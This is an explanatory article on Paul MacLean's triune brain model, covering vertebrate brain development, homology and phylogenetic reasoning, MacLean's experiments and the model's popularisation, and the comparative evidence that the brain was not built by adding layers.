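# The triune brain, comparative neuroanatomy and the division of the brain into learning and steering parts

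## Parts of the vertebrate brain and how anatomists compare them

The triune brain is a model of the human brain that the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed in the second half of the twentieth century. It divides the brain into three layers that evolution supposedly added in order, the first from reptiles, the second from early mammals and the third from later mammals. The model became popular well outside neuroscience, but comparative neuroanatomists, who study how brains differ between species, reject it. A newer proposal, by the researcher Steven Byrnes, divides the brain into a part that learns during an animal's life and a part, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that guides the learning with inborn signals. Judging either proposal requires some knowledge of anatomy and of how biologists work out the history of an organ that leaves almost no fossils.

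### From the embryonic tube to the adult brain

Every vertebrate brain begins as a tube, which forms when a plate of tissue along the embryo's back folds inward until its edges join. In humans the front end of this neural tube starts to become the brain at about 25 days, while the rest becomes the spinal cord, according to Oregon State University's anatomy textbook chapter *14.1 Embryonic Development*. The front end then swells into three sacs in a row: the forebrain, the midbrain and the hindbrain. Fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals all go through these steps, as Queensland Brain Institute's *The brain taking shape* explains, and the differences between the groups appear later. In humans the three sacs start out roughly equal in size, and the forebrain then far outgrows the midbrain.

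The forebrain soon divides into the telencephalon in front and the diencephalon behind it. The telencephalon has a roof, the pallium, and a floor, the subpallium.

| Embryonic division | Main parts it forms in an adult human |
|---|---|
| Hindbrain | Medulla, pons, cerebellum |
| Midbrain | Midbrain, including the superior colliculus |
| Diencephalon | Thalamus, hypothalamus |
| Pallium (roof of the telencephalon) | Neocortex, hippocampus, olfactory cortex, claustrum, part of the amygdala |
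| Subpallium (floor of the telencephalon) | Most of the basal ganglia, part of the amygdala |

The medulla, pons and midbrain together make up the brainstem, which controls breathing and many reflexes, among other things. The cerebellum grows from the hindbrain too, but anatomists count it separately. The superior colliculus is the mammalian name for the optic tectum, the visual roof of the midbrain. Most pathways between the telencephalon and the rest of the nervous system pass through the diencephalon. Its upper part, the thalamus, relays signals to the cortex, and the hypothalamus below regulates hormones, hunger and body temperature. (Textbooks put the hypothalamus in the diencephalon, though anatomists dispute its place in the embryonic layout.)

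Gene activity in the embryo marks out at least four sectors of the pallium, and *Homology of neocortical areas in rats and primates* (2022) lists all four in fish, amphibians, reptiles and mammals. In mammals, the medial sector becomes the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. The dorsal sector forms most of the neocortex, the sheet of six cell layers that covers most of the human brain. The lateral sector forms the claustrum and some neighbouring cortex, and the ventral sector forms the olfactory cortex and part of the amygdala. Fish have a pallium, including a dorsal sector, but only mammals have a neocortex, so the two terms are not synonyms.

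The subpallium forms the striatum and the pallidum, the main parts of the basal ganglia. *Refocusing neuroscience* (Pessoa, Medina and Desfilis, 2022) describes their circuit in mammals. Nearly the whole cortex sends fibres to the striatum, the striatum to the pallidum, the pallidum to the thalamus, and the thalamus back to the cortex. Neuroscientists used to link this loop mainly with movement, but they now also link it with learning and choosing between actions.

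The amygdala, a cluster of cell groups deep in the temporal lobe, spans the border between roof and floor. Its basolateral part comes mostly from the pallium, like the cortex, and sends mainly excitatory signals, while its central part comes from the subpallium, like the striatum, and sends mainly inhibitory ones. Anatomists conventionally class nearly all of the amygdala as "subcortical".

"Subcortical" covers everything in the brain that is not cortex, much as "invertebrate" covers every animal without a backbone. Bazin, Alkemade and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-contrast anatomical subcortical structures parcellation*, report that the human subcortex has more than 450 nuclei, or compact groups of neurons, and that standard brain-scan atlases had depicted only 7 percent of them. Subcortical structures include the thalamus, hypothalamus and midbrain, as well as pallial tissue such as the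 basolateral amygdala and subpallial tissue such as the striatum. They also differ in neuronal density. *Cell Densities in the Mouse Brain* (2018) reports that in mice, neurons are denser in the amygdala and hypothalamus than in the cortex, while their density in the striatum and superior colliculus is equal to the cortex's or lower. Calling a function "subcortical" therefore rules out the cortex but doesn't identify the structure involved.

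### Homology and convergence

To compare two brains, an anatomist first has to decide which parts correspond. The British anatomist Richard Owen, writing before Darwin published his theory, defined a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". After Darwin, biologists explained this sameness by descent, so that two structures are homologous if both derive from one structure in a common ancestor. Faunes, Botelho and colleagues (2015) point out in *On the hodological criterion for homology* that under either definition, anatomists still need a way to establish that two structures are the same.

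Resemblance is a poor guide to homology. *Field Homology in the Brain of Vertebrates* (Puelles and Garcia-Calero, 2026) gives the example of elephant and whale noses, which are homologous but look nothing alike. Separate lineages also often evolve similar structures independently, which is called convergence. Bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs, because birds and bats inherited forelimbs from a common four-legged ancestor, but convergent as wings, because that ancestor could not fly.

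A claim of homology therefore has to specify a level. *Variations of telencephalic development that paved the way for neocortical evolution* (2020) treats the mammalian neocortex, the dorsal cortex of reptiles and the hyperpallium of birds as homologous as products of the dorsal pallium, even though the adult tissues differ in structure, cells and function. Puelles and Garcia-Calero reason in the same way about the pretectum, a region just in front of the midbrain. If it contained three more nuclei in mammals than in birds, the two regions would still be homologous as wholes, because both grow from the same patch of the embryonic tube, but some mammalian nuclei might have no counterpart in the bird. Critics say this standard is so loose that almost anything could meet it. Puelles and Garcia-Calero answer that the claim extends only down to the subdivisions that both species share.

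Many anatomists compare brain parts first by their position and gene activity in the embryo. Embryos of different species resemble one another more than the adults do, so a part that later moves or changes shape may be easy to recognise early on. Puelles and Garcia-Calero recommend comparing only parts that occupy the same place in the embryonic plan, and using the genes active there to find them. They used this method to identify a claustrum in birds, which were thought to have none. In mammals, the claustrum lies beneath the cortex of the insula, a region at the side of the brain. In birds, cells that express the same marker gene lie at the brain's surface, but in the same sector of the pallium.

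Faunes and colleagues do not accept embryonic development as decisive evidence of homology. They cite the embryologist Gavin de Beer, who concluded that homologous organs can grow from different parts of the embryo and under the control of different genes, and that the same genes can control organs that are not homologous. For the adult brain, they give most weight to where a region's input comes from and where its output goes. In their view, these connections with other regions, the sense organs and the muscles are what make a region the neocortex or the amygdala. Puelles and Garcia-Calero reply that similar connections may have evolved convergently in regions of different origin.

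Biologists can now also compare brains by cell type, because they can measure which genes are active in a single cell. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-genome duplication shaped cell-type evolution in the vertebrate brain*, compared brain cells from a human, a mouse, a lizard, a lamprey (a jawless fish) and amphioxus, a small marine relative of the vertebrates. They grouped the vertebrate cells into families with the same controlling genes, such as the excitatory neurons of the telencephalon. About 76 percent of the matches between neurons of different vertebrates were within the same family, as were 91 percent of the matches between other brain cells. Most amphioxus neurons matched no single vertebrate family. Most families therefore probably arose after the amphioxus lineage branched off but before the lineages of living vertebrates split from one another. Some inhibitory neurons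 in the lamprey hindbrain matched poorly, however. Individual cell types are also harder to match across species than families, because one type can split into two within a single lineage.

These kinds of evidence can disagree. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* (2014) points out that embryonic origin, gene activity and connections belong to different levels of biology and may vary independently. Faunes and colleagues add that a shared cell type does not make the regions around it homologous. The best-known dispute is about subdivisions. Some anatomists match a large part of the bird pallium with the neocortex, and others match it with the amygdala and claustrum. Pessoa and colleagues acknowledge competing views of the forebrain's overall plan, but hold that all vertebrate brains share the same basic divisions.

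### Living species and their common ancestors

Brains do not fossilise, so anatomists have little evidence from extinct animals beyond casts of the inside of the skull. They have to infer ancestral brains mainly from living species. The ladder view lines those species up, from lamprey through trout, frog, lizard and mouse to human, and treats the row as if it were a history. It descends from the *scala naturae*, the ranking of nature from low to high that goes back to Aristotle.

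Humans and modern lizards both descend from an early amniote, a member of the group that today includes reptiles, birds and mammals. Lizards are therefore not our ancestors, and their line has been evolving since that common ancestor for as long as ours. Long, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues (2025) explain in *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution* that the deepest split among amniotes separates the mammal line from the line of reptiles and birds. A crocodile is more closely related to a pigeon than to a lizard, and all three are equally distantly related to us.

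Lampreys are also a poor candidate for a surviving ancestor, although they lack jaws and paired fins. *Reconstruction of proto-vertebrate, proto-cyclostome and proto-gnathostome genomes* (2021) cites evidence that lampreys and hagfish, the other living jawless fish, descend from a complex ancestor and evolved their seemingly simple anatomy separately. Living lampreys are not an especially old group either. *Phylogenomic resolution of lampreys* (2025) estimates that their last common ancestor lived about 94 million years ago, in the age of the dinosaurs.

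The last common ancestor of all living vertebrates is far older. The 2021 genome study places it in the early Cambrian, somewhat more than 500 million years ago. A 2026 article on the variable lymphocyte receptor B system in the gut of the sea lamprey puts the split between jawless and jawed vertebrates at about 500 million years ago.

The common ancestor of amniotes is usually dated to about 320 million years ago. Long and colleagues collected 30 estimates from molecular studies, which infer the age of a split from genetic differences between living species. The median was 319 million years, with a range from 308.5 to 334.7 million. These studies use fossils to calibrate their dates, so they are not a fully independent check on the fossil record. Long and colleagues argue for an earlier date, based on clawed footprints from Victoria, Australia, in rock probably between 354 and 359 million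 years old. They attribute the footprints to an amniote, most likely an early member of the reptile line, which would make the common ancestor at least 35 to 40 million years older than the fossils had suggested. In Scientific American's *Newly Discovered Fossil Tracks May Rewrite Early History of Reptiles*, the palaeontologist Steven Salisbury calls the find exciting, provided that its discoverers have interpreted the tracks correctly. On either date, the amniote ancestor lived long after the first vertebrates.

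The tree also helps anatomists estimate when a brain structure arose. Lampreys, ray-finned fish, reptiles and mammals all have an optic tectum. The lamprey line branched off first, then the ray-finned fish, and the reptile and mammal lines split last. If the common ancestor of all four groups had a tectum, the structure could have evolved just once. If it didn't, the tectum must have evolved at least twice, once in the lamprey line and at least once among the other three groups. Biologists prefer the simpler history, a single origin, unless other evidence counts against it. Bennett (2021), in *Five Breakthroughs*, accordingly places the tectum in early vertebrates, along with the pallium, the basal ganglia and the cerebellum.

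This reasoning depends on having the correct evolutionary tree. If hagfish had branched off before lampreys, a structure that lampreys share with jawed vertebrates might have evolved after hagfish split off. *Hagfish genome elucidates vertebrate whole-genome duplication events and their evolutionary consequences* (2024) compared 190 genes and found strong support for placing hagfish and lampreys on one branch. On that tree, the ancestor of all living vertebrates must have had any structure that lampreys and jawed vertebrates both inherited.

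The same counting of gains and losses gives a much later date for the six-layered neocortex. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026) describes it as unique to mammals. One gain on the mammal line explains that, whereas an origin in the first amniotes would require a gain and then a loss on the reptile line. The six layers are therefore probably younger than the split between the two lines, although the dorsal pallium that forms them is much older.

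The simplest evolutionary history is sometimes wrong. Lampreys may lack a structure because their ancestors lost it, and Bennett calls convergence "not the exception, but the rule". The evolutionary tree can also help to reveal convergence. Pessoa and colleagues report that birds and mammals both have loops from the upper part of the striatum through the thalamus and back to the pallium, while in reptiles and amphibians the loops through the thalamus use only the lower part. Birds belong to the reptile branch, and crocodiles are their closest living relatives. If the first amniotes had the extra loops, crocodiles, turtles and lizards must all have lost them, so two separate gains, one in birds and one in mammals, would require fewer changes.

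## What MacLean's triune brain claimed

MacLean came to brain evolution from medicine rather than comparative anatomy. During the Second World War he ran a ward for psychotic soldiers in New Zealand, and afterwards, in private practice in Seattle, he often saw patients whose only symptoms were psychological. In a 1998 autobiography, he recalled his frustration at having no idea where in the brain such symptoms arose. His evolutionary theory grew out of his attempt to explain emotion.

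### From two brains to three

In the late 1940s, at Massachusetts General Hospital, MacLean and a colleague examined 12 patients with symptoms of psychomotor epilepsy. Psychomotor seizures usually occur without convulsions and often begin with a surge of emotion. Standard scalp recordings had shown nothing unusual. The two doctors passed electrodes through the nose to reach the base of the brain, and in most of the patients they found abnormal electrical spikes, strongest at the electrodes nearest the hippocampus. Looking for an explanation, MacLean found a 1937 paper by the anatomist James Papez. Papez had proposed that emotion arises in a loop from the hippocampus through the hypothalamus and thalamus to the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere.

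MacLean built on this in a 1949 paper. He proposed that the evolutionarily old cortex around the brainstem was the seat of emotion, and named it the "visceral brain". Anatomists at the time linked this cortex mainly with smell. He wrote that the intellect worked in the newest part of the brain, while emotional behaviour remained under the control of "a relatively crude and primitive system". In 1952 he changed the name to "limbic system", because physiologists used "visceral" only for glands and hollow organs. The new name came from the French anatomist Paul Broca, who in 1878 had described a "great limbic lobe" in many kinds of mammal. Broca had already contrasted this lobe, as a brutish brain, with the intellectual brain formed by the rest of the cortex.

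MacLean at first described only two brains, an old one and a new one. *Lucky Triune Brain*, Pogliano's history based on MacLean's archive, dates the third to 1959. That year, in a discussion with the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie, MacLean proposed that humans have three types of brain, one of them basically reptilian. The first known drawing of the three dates from 1965. In 1969 MacLean lectured on them at Queen's University in Ontario, and press reports gave the impression that three separate brains direct human behaviour. To correct this, he adopted the word "triune", meaning three in one, and put it in the title when he published the lectures in 1973. His 1990 book, *The Triune Brain in Evolution*, gathered four decades of work into 29 chapters, but some reviewers judged it out of date.

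The idea of a layered brain is much older than MacLean. Wiest (2012), in *Neural and Mental Hierarchies*, traces it to the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who thought that nervous systems became more complex by adding new formations on top of old ones. The neurologist John Hughlings Jackson applied this idea to patients. He thought that the higher centres inhibit the lower ones, so damage to a higher centre releases behaviour from an earlier stage of evolution.

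MacLean drew his anatomy from Ludwig Edinger, C. Judson Herrick and Elizabeth Crosby, who compared the brains of vertebrates in the early twentieth century. Anatomists of that period wrongly believed that the basal ganglia dominate the forebrains of reptiles and birds, and this gave MacLean a reason to call the human basal ganglia reptilian. He also credited Herrick with the idea that nature has already done every experiment for us, but when MacLean wrote to ask about it, Herrick could not point to any sentence where he had said so.

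### The structures and behaviours in each layer

| Layer | Main structures | Behaviour MacLean assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reptilian complex | Striatum, pallidum and neighbouring cell groups | Daily routines, defence of territory, displays used in greeting, threat, courtship and submission |
| Limbic system (paleomammalian brain) | Hippocampus, amygdala, septum, hypothalamus, cingulate cortex | Emotional feeling, feeding, fighting, sex, care of the young, play |
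| Neomammalian brain | Neocortex | Language, problem solving, memory for detail, planning |

MacLean arrived at the reptilian complex by elimination. He counted about 25 forms of behaviour that reptiles, birds and mammals share, and asked which part of the brain could produce them. Classical experiments had shown that the lower brainstem and spinal cord cannot direct behaviour on their own, so he looked to the forebrain. The cortex of reptiles and birds seemed too small and simple for the job. That left the basal ganglia, which in these animals resemble those of mammals in anatomy and chemistry. The argument depends on the old belief about reptile and bird forebrains, and it fails if these animals have a large and capable pallium.

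The boundaries of this layer also changed. In the 1965 lecture, MacLean's reptilian brain included the basal ganglia, the midbrain and much of the reticular system, a network of cells in the brainstem. In his later writing it included only the basal ganglia, and the lower brainstem became part of a "neural chassis" beneath all three layers. Popular versions often equate the reptilian brain with the brainstem instead. Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022), in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, summarise the theory as a division into brainstem, limbic system and cortex, with the brainstem responsible for fight or flight. Evidence about the brainstem therefore counts for or against some versions of the reptilian layer, but not the one in MacLean's later work.

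MacLean divided the limbic system into three parts. The part around the amygdala served self-preservation, including the search for food and the fighting this may involve. The part around the septum served sex, courtship and sociability. The newest part, which joins the cingulate cortex to the thalamus, had no clear counterpart in reptiles. MacLean linked it with three behaviors that in his view set mammals apart: nursing and maternal care, calls between mother and young, and play. He described the other two parts as older, which implies that much of the "early mammalian" brain existed before mammals did.

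### Four separate claims

MacLean presented the triune brain as one idea, but it contains at least four claims, and evidence against one may leave another untouched.

1. **Evolution added the layers in sequence.** In 1965 MacLean compared the nervous system to a house "to which wings and superstructure are added". A year earlier, in a passage that Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen quote in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), he had written that thrifty nature threw nothing away as it developed its model. He did not think that we descend from modern lizards. No living reptile is directly in line with mammals, as he acknowledged, and he studied lizards because one early relative of mammals had a similar skeleton. Nor did he think that reptiles have no pallium at all. In the 1965 lecture he allowed them a "cerebral mantle" that had not yet become true cortex.

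2. **Each layer is a semi-independent brain.** MacLean compared the layers to three linked biological computers. Each had "its own special intelligence", as well as a separate subjectivity, memory, motor functions and sense of time and space. He offered the comparison as a popular way of putting it, and he chose "triune" partly to rule out complete autonomy. The layers exchange information, he explained, and each gains more from the exchange than it could obtain alone. But he still expected them to be able to "operate somewhat independently".

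3. **Each layer has its own kind of function.** The reptilian complex provides instinct and routine, the limbic system emotion, and the neocortex reason. In 1975 MacLean coined names for the three mentalities: protomentation, emotomentation and ratiomentation. He did not keep them strictly apart. Some patients with psychomotor epilepsy have sudden, free-floating feelings that something is real, true or important. MacLean concluded that the neocortex depends on the limbic system for any conviction that an idea is true.

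4. **The layers conflict, and the newest restrains the older ones.** In the 1950s MacLean was already writing of a "schizophysiology", a split between an animal brain and a human one. By 1977, as Wiest reports, he was attributing the conflict to differences in chemistry and anatomy that hinder communication between the layers. MacLean hoped that people would learn to "domesticate" their emotions, and in the published Queen's lectures he called the control of reptilian intolerance and territorial struggle the most explosive issue of the time. He relied for this on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the neocortex. Yet he also traced its capacity for empathy to its links with the cingulate cortex, so in his account the newest layer needs an older one in order to civilise the rest.

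If the first vertebrates already had all three layers, the first claim would be false, but the neocortex might still restrain the basal ganglia. Conversely, the layers could have appeared one after another and still work as a single system.

### The experiments behind the model

MacLean was an experimenter for most of his career. From 1971 he had a laboratory on a farm at Poolesville, Maryland, where he could watch animals in more natural conditions. His main method was to damage part of an animal's brain and record which normal behaviours disappeared.

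The largest study used squirrel monkeys, small South American primates. Males of one variety react to their own reflection much as they do to another monkey, by vocalising, spreading a thigh and showing a full erection. MacLean tested 105 monkeys throughout the year, in sets of 30 trials, and found that the display occurred 82 percent of the time, which gave him a stable baseline. He then damaged various parts of the neocortex, the limbic system and the striatal region in more than 115 animals. The crucial site was the front inner part of the pallidum, where several systems involved in the display converge. Monkeys with damage there stopped displaying. Each monkey had also had its own way of looking into the mirror, and this changed after the damage.

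Squirrel monkeys use the same display in courtship and in aggression, so MacLean inferred that the pallidum takes part in both. The result shows that the display needs the pallidum, but not that the pallidum contains the whole programme. The pallidum also relays signals from the cortex and striatum, so damaging it could abolish a display that other regions organise.

MacLean and Neil Greenberg ran a neater experiment on the green anole, a lizard whose males challenge rivals with a display. The lizard's optic nerves cross almost completely, so each eye sends its signals to the opposite side of the brain. The experimenters damaged one side, covered one eye and then removed a screen to reveal a rival in the next enclosure. By testing each eye separately, they could use each animal as its own control. Lizards with damage to the reptilian complex failed to display when they saw the rival with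 the eye connected to the damaged side, but still displayed when they used the other eye. Damage elsewhere had no such effect, even in the dorsal ventricular ridge, a large pallial structure in reptiles.

The two studies are good evidence that the basal ganglia contribute to social displays in a primate and in a reptile, which supports part of the third claim. They can't support the first claim, because experiments on living lizards and monkeys don't show whether the limbic system and neocortex evolved later than the basal ganglia.

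The best test of whether the older layers can manage without the neocortex was an experiment on hamsters, published in 1981. Michael Murphy, MacLean and their colleague Hamilton removed the neocortex from newborn hamsters and left the limbic system and basal ganglia intact. The animals grew normally and developed every form of behaviour typical of hamsters, as well as the usual daily routine. They played, mated and reared young. When the operation also destroyed the cingulate cortex, the hamsters never began to play, although play normally appears at around 13 days, and the females had marked deficits in maternal behaviour.

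This is the strongest support MacLean had for the second claim, but it shows only that a hamster can do without its neocortex, not that the basal ganglia could control a hamster's behaviour without the limbic system or that each layer has its own memory and subjectivity. A brain damaged at birth may also reorganise in ways that an adult brain cannot. The hamsters are hard to reconcile with the fourth claim too. If the neocortex existed mainly to restrain the older layers, animals without one should have behaved without restraint, but MacLean described them as normal.

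MacLean had further evidence about the cingulate cortex. Stamm's 1954 work on rats had linked it with nest-building, nursing and retrieving pups. MacLean and John Newman later removed a strip of cingulate and adjoining cortex from squirrel monkeys, and the animals permanently stopped making spontaneous separation cries, the calls a monkey gives when it is apart from its companions.

Evidence from human patients was more indirect. MacLean cited a group of 18 people with Huntington's disease, which mainly damages the striatum. One of the earliest symptoms was an inability to start and carry through the day's activities, and one patient, a dentist, could no longer follow the familiar steps of filling a tooth. MacLean interpreted these symptoms as a loss of routines, though the doctors who described the patients did not mention routines. His interpretation fits the case reports well enough, but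 many other failures of memory or planning could look the same.

None of these experiments measured conflict between layers. Better evidence that higher layers restrain lower ones came from Jackson's tradition in neurology. Newborn babies grasp whatever touches their palm, and the reflex disappears as the frontal cortex matures. Wiest notes that it can return in adults after damage to the frontal lobes. The frontal cortex evidently inhibits some lower circuits, but suppressing a grasp reflex is very different from reason controlling a reptilian drive for territory.

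### How the triune brain became popular

The writer Arthur Koestler brought MacLean's theory its first large audience. He met MacLean in 1965 and devoted a chapter to the theory in *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967). Koestler argued that the human brain had grown too fast for evolution to connect the new parts properly with the old, which left a streak of insanity in the species. He took the idea of a badly coordinated brain from MacLean and added his own conclusion that humans are an evolutionary mistake. MacLean read the draft and praised it as a remarkable synthesis. Two years later, according to Pogliano, MacLean was worried by the naivety of a seminar on whether the human brain was an evolutionary mistake.

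The astronomer Carl Sagan brought the theory to many more people. After hearing MacLean lecture in 1971, Sagan wrote to him that the three brains recalled Freud's id, ego and superego and Plato's image of the soul as a charioteer with two horses. Sagan's book *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), which has a chapter on the theory, won a Pulitzer Prize. He later treated the layers almost as moral characters. In a 1981 lecture at the West Point military academy, he said the enemy of freedom was in the reptilian complex, and he wrote to MacLean that this layer "tends to be less helpful in most situations".

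MacLean was partly responsible for the cruder, popular version of his theory, which an article from McGill University describes as a crocodile, a mouse and a human fighting for control of the body. He had been telling audiences since 1960 that a psychiatrist who asks a patient to lie on the couch is asking him to lie down beside a horse and a crocodile. But he objected when people concluded that mute, preprogrammed forces govern everything we do. In a 1979 interview with *Science*, he was optimistic about humanity, provided people learned to use their prefrontal cortex.

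MacLean's ideas were relevant to psychotherapists from the start. In the 1949 paper he suggested that patients with psychosomatic illness cannot put their emotions into words because the visceral brain cannot use language. He concluded that a doctor should expect little from talking at first and rely on a kindly manner and tone of voice. In 1973 he spoke on "Psychoanalyzing the Triune Brain" to more than 500 people at a meeting of the American Psychoanalytic Association. Evolutionary psychiatrists later used the model to explain symptoms as old survival strategies in the wrong setting. On this view, depression might resemble the submissive behaviour that keeps the peace in a group of animals. In *Waking the Tiger*, Peter Levine used the three brains to explain a therapy for trauma.

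The picture became so familiar in academic psychology that authors did not always name MacLean. Cesario and colleagues found versions of it in theories of personality, attention, morality and market economics. They quote the social psychologists Dijksterhuis and Bargh, who wrote in 2001 that the frog and the fish are still in us, and that humans have the advantage of newer systems for inhibiting them.

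Cesario and colleagues also sampled 20 introductory psychology textbooks published between 2009 and 2017. Fourteen covered brain evolution, and 12 of those (86 percent) contained at least one error of this kind. The other two gave an account that comparative neurobiologists would accept. The most widely used textbook described a progression from sharks, whose brains mainly regulate survival, to rodents, with emotion and better memory, and then to humans, with foresight. It compared the brain to a landscape in which new layers cover old ones.

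The survey counted mistakes about how brains evolve, such as the belief that new structures sit on top of old ones. A textbook can make that mistake without adopting MacLean's three layers, so Salon (2020) went slightly too far in reporting the survey as proof that the triune brain remains a staple of textbooks. The sample of twenty books was small, but large enough to show that the error was common.

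### What defenders wanted to keep

The best-known defender was Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in animals by stimulating their brains electrically. He accepted that specialists had criticised the accuracy of the triune image and that every part of the brain can be reached from every other by some route. In a passage that Wiest quotes, he nevertheless called the image "a useful overview of mammalian brain organization above the lower brain stem". He valued its map of functions, and his own theory kept a hierarchy of three levels. Instinctive emotions, which he traced to brain systems that all mammals share, come first. Learning and memory build on them, and thought builds on both. This hierarchy preserves much of the third claim and some of the fourth, but it doesn't require three brains with separate intelligences.

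Others defended the breadth of MacLean's project. Detlef Ploog, a German psychiatrist who had worked with him on squirrel monkeys, valued the triune brain as a link between psychiatry, neuroscience and the social sciences. In 2002 Gerald Cory and Russell Gardner published a volume of twenty largely favourable contributions. They argued that MacLean was addressing large questions about human behaviour while his critics cared more about fine technical ones. This explains the tension between the two camps but doesn't answer the criticism that the anatomy is wrong.

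Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist who studies brain evolution, took a position between the two. He told Pogliano that the model rested on a long-abandoned belief in evolutionary progress and too narrow a view of comparative anatomy. He added that a theory can be useful without being right if it leads to useful research, as MacLean's had. Citation patterns fit that judgement, since Cesario and colleagues found that neuroscientists cite MacLean's experimental papers, while psychologists outside neuroscience cite the ones about the triune brain.

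## Why the brain was not built by adding layers

Fish have basal ganglia, reptiles have a limbic system, and the mammals that branched off earliest have a neocortex. If evolution had built the brain in MacLean's order, each of these groups should lack that structure. MacLean's other claims, about how separate the layers are, what each one does and whether they conflict, rest on different premises and need different evidence.

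### The order in which the parts appeared

The basal ganglia, MacLean's reptilian complex, are much older than reptiles. The best evidence comes from lampreys, which Sten Grillner's group at the Karolinska Institute has studied. *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action* (Frost-Nylén, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the circuit works in mammals. Neurons at its output end fire continuously, even at rest, and inhibit the centres in the midbrain and brainstem that produce eye movements, walking and other actions. Neurons in the striatum stay silent until strong signals from the cortex and thalamus excite them. About half of them connect directly to the output end. When these fire, they silence the output neurons, which allows a motor centre to act. The other half belong to an indirect pathway with the opposite effect. Dopamine excites the direct pathway and inhibits the indirect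 one, which favours movement.

Lampreys have the same circuit, with matching connections, transmitters, receptors and ion channels. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* traces both pathways in lampreys as well as mammals. It also seems that the circuit does the same job in both. According to *The Dopaminergic Control of Movement* (2021), a toxin that depletes dopamine makes lampreys rigid and slow to move and react, much like people with Parkinson's disease. However, *The Dopamine D2 Receptor Gene in Lamprey, Its Expression in the Striatum* (2012) notes that two parts of the pallidum intermingle in lampreys and birds but are separate in mammals.

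So many shared details are unlikely to have evolved twice. The common ancestor of lampreys and mammals therefore probably had basal ganglia about 500 million years ago, long before there were reptiles.

MacLean's reason for calling the basal ganglia reptilian was also wrong. McGill University's *The Triune Brain/Limbic System Model* explains that anatomists had mistaken the reptilian dorsal ventricular ridge for a huge striatum because it lies in a similar position. The ridge's chemistry and connections later showed that it belongs to the pallium.

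The limbic system did not begin with mammals either. Fish, amphibians and reptiles all have a hypothalamus and a medial pallium, the region that forms the hippocampus in mammals. MacLean partly accepted this, so his case for an early mammalian layer depended on the cingulate cortex and the maternal behaviour he linked with it. Only mammals nurse, but most birds and some fish also look after their young, so parental care in general doesn't require a mammalian cingulate cortex.

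MacLean was closer to the truth about some of the connections between brain regions. The Papez circuit is a loop that links the hippocampus, hypothalamus, thalamus and cingulate cortex. According to McGill University, it is absent in fish and amphibians and rudimentary in reptiles. If that is right, early mammals inherited most of the parts and developed the connections between them further.

The neocortex appeared early in the history of mammals. All living mammals have one, including the platypus and the echidnas, whose line branched off before all the others. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestor had one too. Anatomists know of no stage at which mammals had a limbic system but no neocortex. Cesario and colleagues point out that even the prefrontal cortex is present in all mammals, although researchers still argue about whether it is unusually large in humans. Reptiles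 and birds lack the neocortex's six layers but have counterparts of it in their pallium.

Cesario and colleagues attribute MacLean's mistake to the idea that evolution adds new structures on top of old ones, like layers of rock. Evolution more often reshapes what is already there. Bat wings, for example, are modified forelimbs, not extra limbs. Brain complexity also increased separately in several lineages, rather than along a single route that ends with humans. These lineages include some sharks, bony fish and birds, and, among invertebrates, octopuses and some insects.

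### How separate the layers are

MacLean described the three layers as "radically different in structure and chemistry", as quoted by Steffen and colleagues. If each layer were a semi-independent brain, its own circuits should do most of its processing, while the other layers supply extra information. The striatum does not fit this description because it has no neurons of its own that release glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, so it depends largely on the cortex and thalamus to become active.

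The striatum's internal divisions also follow its connections with other parts of the brain. Frost-Nylén and colleagues report that in rodents, one region of the striatum receives signals mainly from the motor areas of the cortex, a second from the association areas, and a third from limbic areas. Within the motor region, separate channels for the forelimb, hindlimb, trunk and face run from the cortex through the striatum to the output end of the basal ganglia. The main connections therefore cross MacLean's layers. The Stockholm group holds that neither the cortex nor the basal ganglia can be understood without the other.

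Structures below the cortex do have a modest degree of independence from it. When experimenters used light to switch on neurons in the tongue area of a mouse's striatum, the mouse licked almost at once, without a simultaneous command from the motor cortex. Many mammals also keep much of their behaviour after losing the frontal lobes or even larger parts of the cortex, which agrees with MacLean's experiment on hamsters. But a circuit's ability to trigger a lick on its own doesn't show that it is a separate brain with its own memory, subjectivity and sense of time.

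Steffen and colleagues use studies of human brain networks to argue against separate layers. The default mode network, which is most active when people rest or let their minds wander, connects areas of the neocortex to the cingulate cortex and the hippocampus. Another network, which regulates the body's internal state, runs from the cingulate, insular and frontal cortex through the amygdala, hypothalamus and lower striatum to the spinal cord. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the wiring of the striatum, because MacLean expected the layers to exchange signals and never specified how much exchange would count against his theory.

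### What each layer does

If each layer had its own kind of function, limbic structures would deal mainly with emotion, and other structures would not. The hippocampus fits this view worst. Steffen and colleagues cite a 2012 review in which Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for his work on fear, treats it as a structure for memory and not essentially for emotion. The rest of the Papez circuit is not clearly emotional either. Some cells at every stage of the circuit respond to the direction of the head, according to McGill University, and damage to the part in the hypothalamus disrupts rats' memory for places. Conversely, Pogliano notes, Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen pointed out in 1983 that areas outside the limbic system play a decisive part in emotion.

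The basal ganglia, which underlie the inborn displays that MacLean studied, also help mammals learn new skills. Dopamine signals how well a movement turned out, and the animal learns as this signal strengthens or weakens connections in the striatum over time.

The division of functions rested on an assumption that the older layers had barely changed. *Triune brain myth*, a set of notes to the book *How Emotions Are Made*, attributes to MacLean the view that the limbic system is virtually the same in humans and other mammals. Barger, Hanson and colleagues (2014) tested this view in *Evidence for evolutionary specialization in human limbic structures*. They measured brain structures in apes and calculated how large each one should be in an ape with cerebral hemispheres as big as ours. The human hippocampus was 50 percent larger than predicted, and the lateral nucleus of the amygdala was 37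 percent larger. Two regions of the frontal cortex, supposedly the most advanced part of the newest layer, were smaller than predicted, the medial one by 26 percent and the dorsal one by 29 percent.

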